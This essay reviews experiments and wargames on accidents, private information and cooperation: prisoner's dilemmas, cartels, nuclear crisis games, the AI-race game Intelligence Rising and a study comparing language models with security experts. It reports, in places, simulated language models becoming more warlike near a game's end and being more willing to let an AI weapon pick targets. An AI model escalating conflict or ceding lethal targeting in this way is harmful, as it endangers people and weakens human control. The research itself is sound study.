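In Payne's simulated nuclear crisis, a language model learned when its own move had been an accident, but its rival did not. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, put 384 people at Harvard in a similar position in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the main conditions, each move had a 1 in 8 chance of being switched to its opposite. Players learned when their own moves had been switched, but they saw only what the other player did, not what that player had intended.

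People often tolerated a first defection when it might have been an accident. In the noisy conditions where cooperation was an equilibrium, players kept cooperating 63–77% of the time after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in comparable games without accidents. They were also somewhat more willing to try again after cooperation had broken down (18–33%, compared with 6–28%). Common strategies included punishing only after two defections in a row, and giving up on the partner for good only after two or three. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016.

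The effect of accidents on cooperation depended on how common they were. With the highest rewards for cooperation, players cooperated 78% of the time without accidents, 82% when 1 move in 16 went wrong, and 59% when 1 in 8 did. Even at the lower rate, a pair trying to cooperate had about a 64% chance of at least one accident in eight rounds, the average length of a match. Tit-for-tat eventually breaks down at any error rate, but people who use more lenient strategies in short matches seem able to keep cooperating despite occasional accidents.

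Payne's models, by contrast, often took their rivals' accidents as signs of bad character. That doesn't show that models are less forgiving than people. The people had been told exactly how common accidents were, and a partner's accidental defection cost them only about 10 to 27 cents, depending on the version of the game. They also had no territory to lose and no memory system that labelled large surprises as deceptions.

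Two experiments described by Aoyagi and colleagues give fairly good evidence that revealing an error can protect cooperation. In a 2015 study by Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, players could see each other's intended moves, and they mostly ignored accidents. Robert Feinberg and Christopher Snyder (2002) sometimes altered the payoffs that players saw in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Players cooperated less when nobody told them afterwards than when somebody did. Payne's tournament didn't test announced accidents, and these experiments are the closest substitute. In both, though, the information came from the experimenter, whom players had no reason to distrust, whereas South would have to decide whether to believe North.

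### Larger groups and real cartels

Most of these games had two players who stayed together for a whole match. Cooperation is much more fragile when partners keep changing. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which players in groups of 6 or 14 got a new partner every round. Each player saw its current partner's move correctly but had no record of what that partner had done to others. In theory, everyone could have cooperated by treating any defection as the end of cooperation for the whole group, but the groups could not sustain cooperation. In later experiments, Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found that cooperation was possible only in very small groups.

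A race between several AI developers falls between these two designs. The same companies meet repeatedly, but one may not know what two others have agreed or done to each other. If East quarrels with South and then behaves coldly towards North, North, unaware of the quarrel, may take the coldness personally.

Companies that depend on secret cooperation also seem to find private records a problem. Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz, whose work Aoyagi and colleagues cite, found that illegal cartels for citric acid, lysine and vitamins worked hard to share each member's sales figures with the others. The cartels also used sales between members to transfer profits. Relying on private estimates of who was cheating would have left less evidence for investigators, so the cartels' willingness to take the extra risk suggests that they didn't think private estimates were enough.

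### Hidden weaknesses in a nuclear crisis

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied hidden capabilities in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a crisis wargame with 580 players. They varied information about the computer systems that governments use to control nuclear weapons. Teams might have a secret cyber weapon that could exploit a weakness in the rival's system, or learn that their own system was vulnerable.

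The games gave little support to the worry that a team which feared losing control of its nuclear weapons would use them first. Fear and uncertainty about a team's own weaknesses created no immediate incentive for a first strike. Teams with a cyber weapon of their own were more dangerous, because confidence in it encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerable teams were more inclined to let commanders launch without further orders, or to automate the decision. Either measure keeps a deterrent working if communications fail, but makes an accidental launch more likely.

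The cyber weapon result fits Fearon's argument about secrets that lose their value once a rival knows about them. But a team with a cyber weapon had more power as well as more knowledge, and might have been just as aggressive if its rival had known about the weapon. To separate the two effects, some rivals would have to know about the flaw the weapon exploits but be unable to fix it in time.

### Secret research and stolen models

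*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. Two teams usually play the governments of the US and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. On each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects. All teams commit to their decisions before learning the others' choices.

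A team can keep its actions or its research secret. The facilitator works out the results in private and decides what each team learns. For example, a company might sign a treaty to stop advanced research but continue in secret, while a government secretly breaks into the company's network. Whether a theft succeeds depends on dice and on each side's "cyber power", a score that teams can build up over the game. If the teams have agreed to a treaty, the facilitator may privately ask each one whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if the teams have put more effort into verification.

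*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects three facilitators' impressions of 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In most games, most actors behaved deceptively, acting underhandedly in private and criticizing others in public for doing the same. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually defected.

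Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. It mattered most near the end of a game, when one alliance often led in research and the other in cyber power. The leaders in research might spend the whole game building an advantage, then discover on the last turn that their rivals had stolen it. Facilitators say that this frequently caught players by surprise. Some responded with cyber or military attacks, and others opened negotiations. Sometimes nobody responded, and both alliances rolled dice to see whether their AI was safe.

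Surprise may not explain the attacks, because a theft also closes the gap between the two sides. A team that knew about the theft from the start might still have attacked when its rival was about to finish. Teams that had fallen behind also attacked front-runners in quite a few games, and some of them knew about the front-runner's project only because the research was public. When all research was public, a race between the companies still almost always developed. The facilitators' experience therefore gives little reason to think that openness alone would prevent a race.

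Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that building up military power could be less destabilizing than building up cyber power, and suggest that this may be because teams could see military build-ups but often not cyber ones. One might expect the opposite, given the damage the weapons do. Another possible explanation is that players used cyber power more readily because they seemed to think it broke fewer norms.

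Some of the paper's lessons were built into the game's rules. One is that governments will constantly be catching up with companies because they know less about new AI systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments took early action. Companies did race ahead in most games, which shows that players rarely took enough action, but not how far behind real governments are. Teams could also win through any one kind of power, so they had a reason to collect it whatever they believed about their rivals.

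The players were not typical of governments or AI companies either, although at least 39 of the 43 games included someone who worked in AI or was training to. No team in the observed games delayed launching its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though facilitators offered this choice in almost every game and many players knew about the dangers and spent much of the game talking about safety. But the players also knew that the game was about to end and that nobody would die if the dice went badly. Chupilkin's language models became much more warlike when they were told which round was the last, and a final turn might have a similar effect on people.

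The evidence is also thin. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, decided what happened after many of the moves, and wrote the paper with one other colleague. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and much of the rest depends on memory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that the facilitators regularly exchanged experiences, so their impressions aren't independent.

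A facilitator could test the effect of late discovery by announcing thefts immediately in half of the games and keeping them secret in the other half. This would take many games. If 30% of games ended in an attack when thefts were announced and 60% did when thefts were kept secret, a test with all 43 games would only just detect the difference.

### Deciding whether to believe a report

RAND, an American research organization, runs exercises in which players advise a US president and face no rival team. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of one scenario. Players first read intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence within 12 months. On the second turn, they learn that a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to artificial general intelligence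 and wants the government's support.

Players therefore had to judge how realistic China's timetable was and whether the American company was right about its own system. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. A government may know almost as little about a domestic company as about a foreign rival, and the company has a reason to exaggerate if it wants public money.

Everyone had read the same reports, but much of the disagreement was about what they meant. Players who thought that the first to reach general AI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses and were willing to bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about the safety of AI itself were more open to an understanding with China. Better intelligence about China's progress might not have brought these two groups much closer.

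Because every run used the same scenario, the exercise can't show how much the reports influenced the recommendations. RAND could easily vary the reports, for example by describing the one about China as well confirmed in some runs and as a single source's claim in others. The exercise also leaves out misunderstanding between the two sides, because there was no Chinese team and the players never had to wonder what Beijing had learned about the American company.

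### Experts compared with language models

If language models behave as people do in crises, researchers could use them to run the thousands of games that testing private records would require. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Human vs. Machine* with a wargame played by 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now out of date, simulate teams playing the same game, and drew on the backgrounds of the first 107 experts to make the simulated players realistic.

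The game is about a crisis near Taiwan between an American carrier group and many Chinese militia boats. Teams first set the rules for a new AI-controlled weapon. The researchers told each team that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or poorly trained, choosing both at random. Every team then learned that the weapon had misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia. The researchers also told each team, again at random, that China wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

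What the experts learned about China's intentions, or the rival's type, affected their choices. What they learned about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training, which bear on how likely their own side was to make an execution error, had no detectable effect. It would be worrying if real decision-makers ignored this second kind of information, because a government about to deploy an unreliable weapon should expect to have to explain an accident. But if the 48 teams were split evenly, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 28 percentage points in how often teams chose an action.

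The models' choices overlapped with the experts'. Out of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. "About as often" here means that the difference wasn't statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with so few human teams. The models also differed from the experts in ways that would matter in a crisis. All three were more likely to order that the ship hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. When the instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often than when they didn't. (The first priority was to protect American lives, which may explain it.)

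The simulated teams were also too uniform. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the models did, and the discussions they wrote contained very little real disagreement. A single model wrote every team member's part, so the result resembles what Zhou and colleagues found when one model wrote both sides of a social encounter. A human team might include one person who suspects a hostile report is a mistake and argues the others out of retaliating. A simulation in which everyone agrees could miss this and so exaggerate the harm done by a false report.

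In Lamparth and colleagues' game, the Americans know what caused the misfire but the Chinese may not, much like the accidents in Payne's tournament. But the experts only planned a response to a China that the researchers had scripted. Researchers could run the same crisis with a second team playing China, and hide the cause of the misfire from that team in half of the games. This could show whether people explain such an accident and whether the other side believes them.
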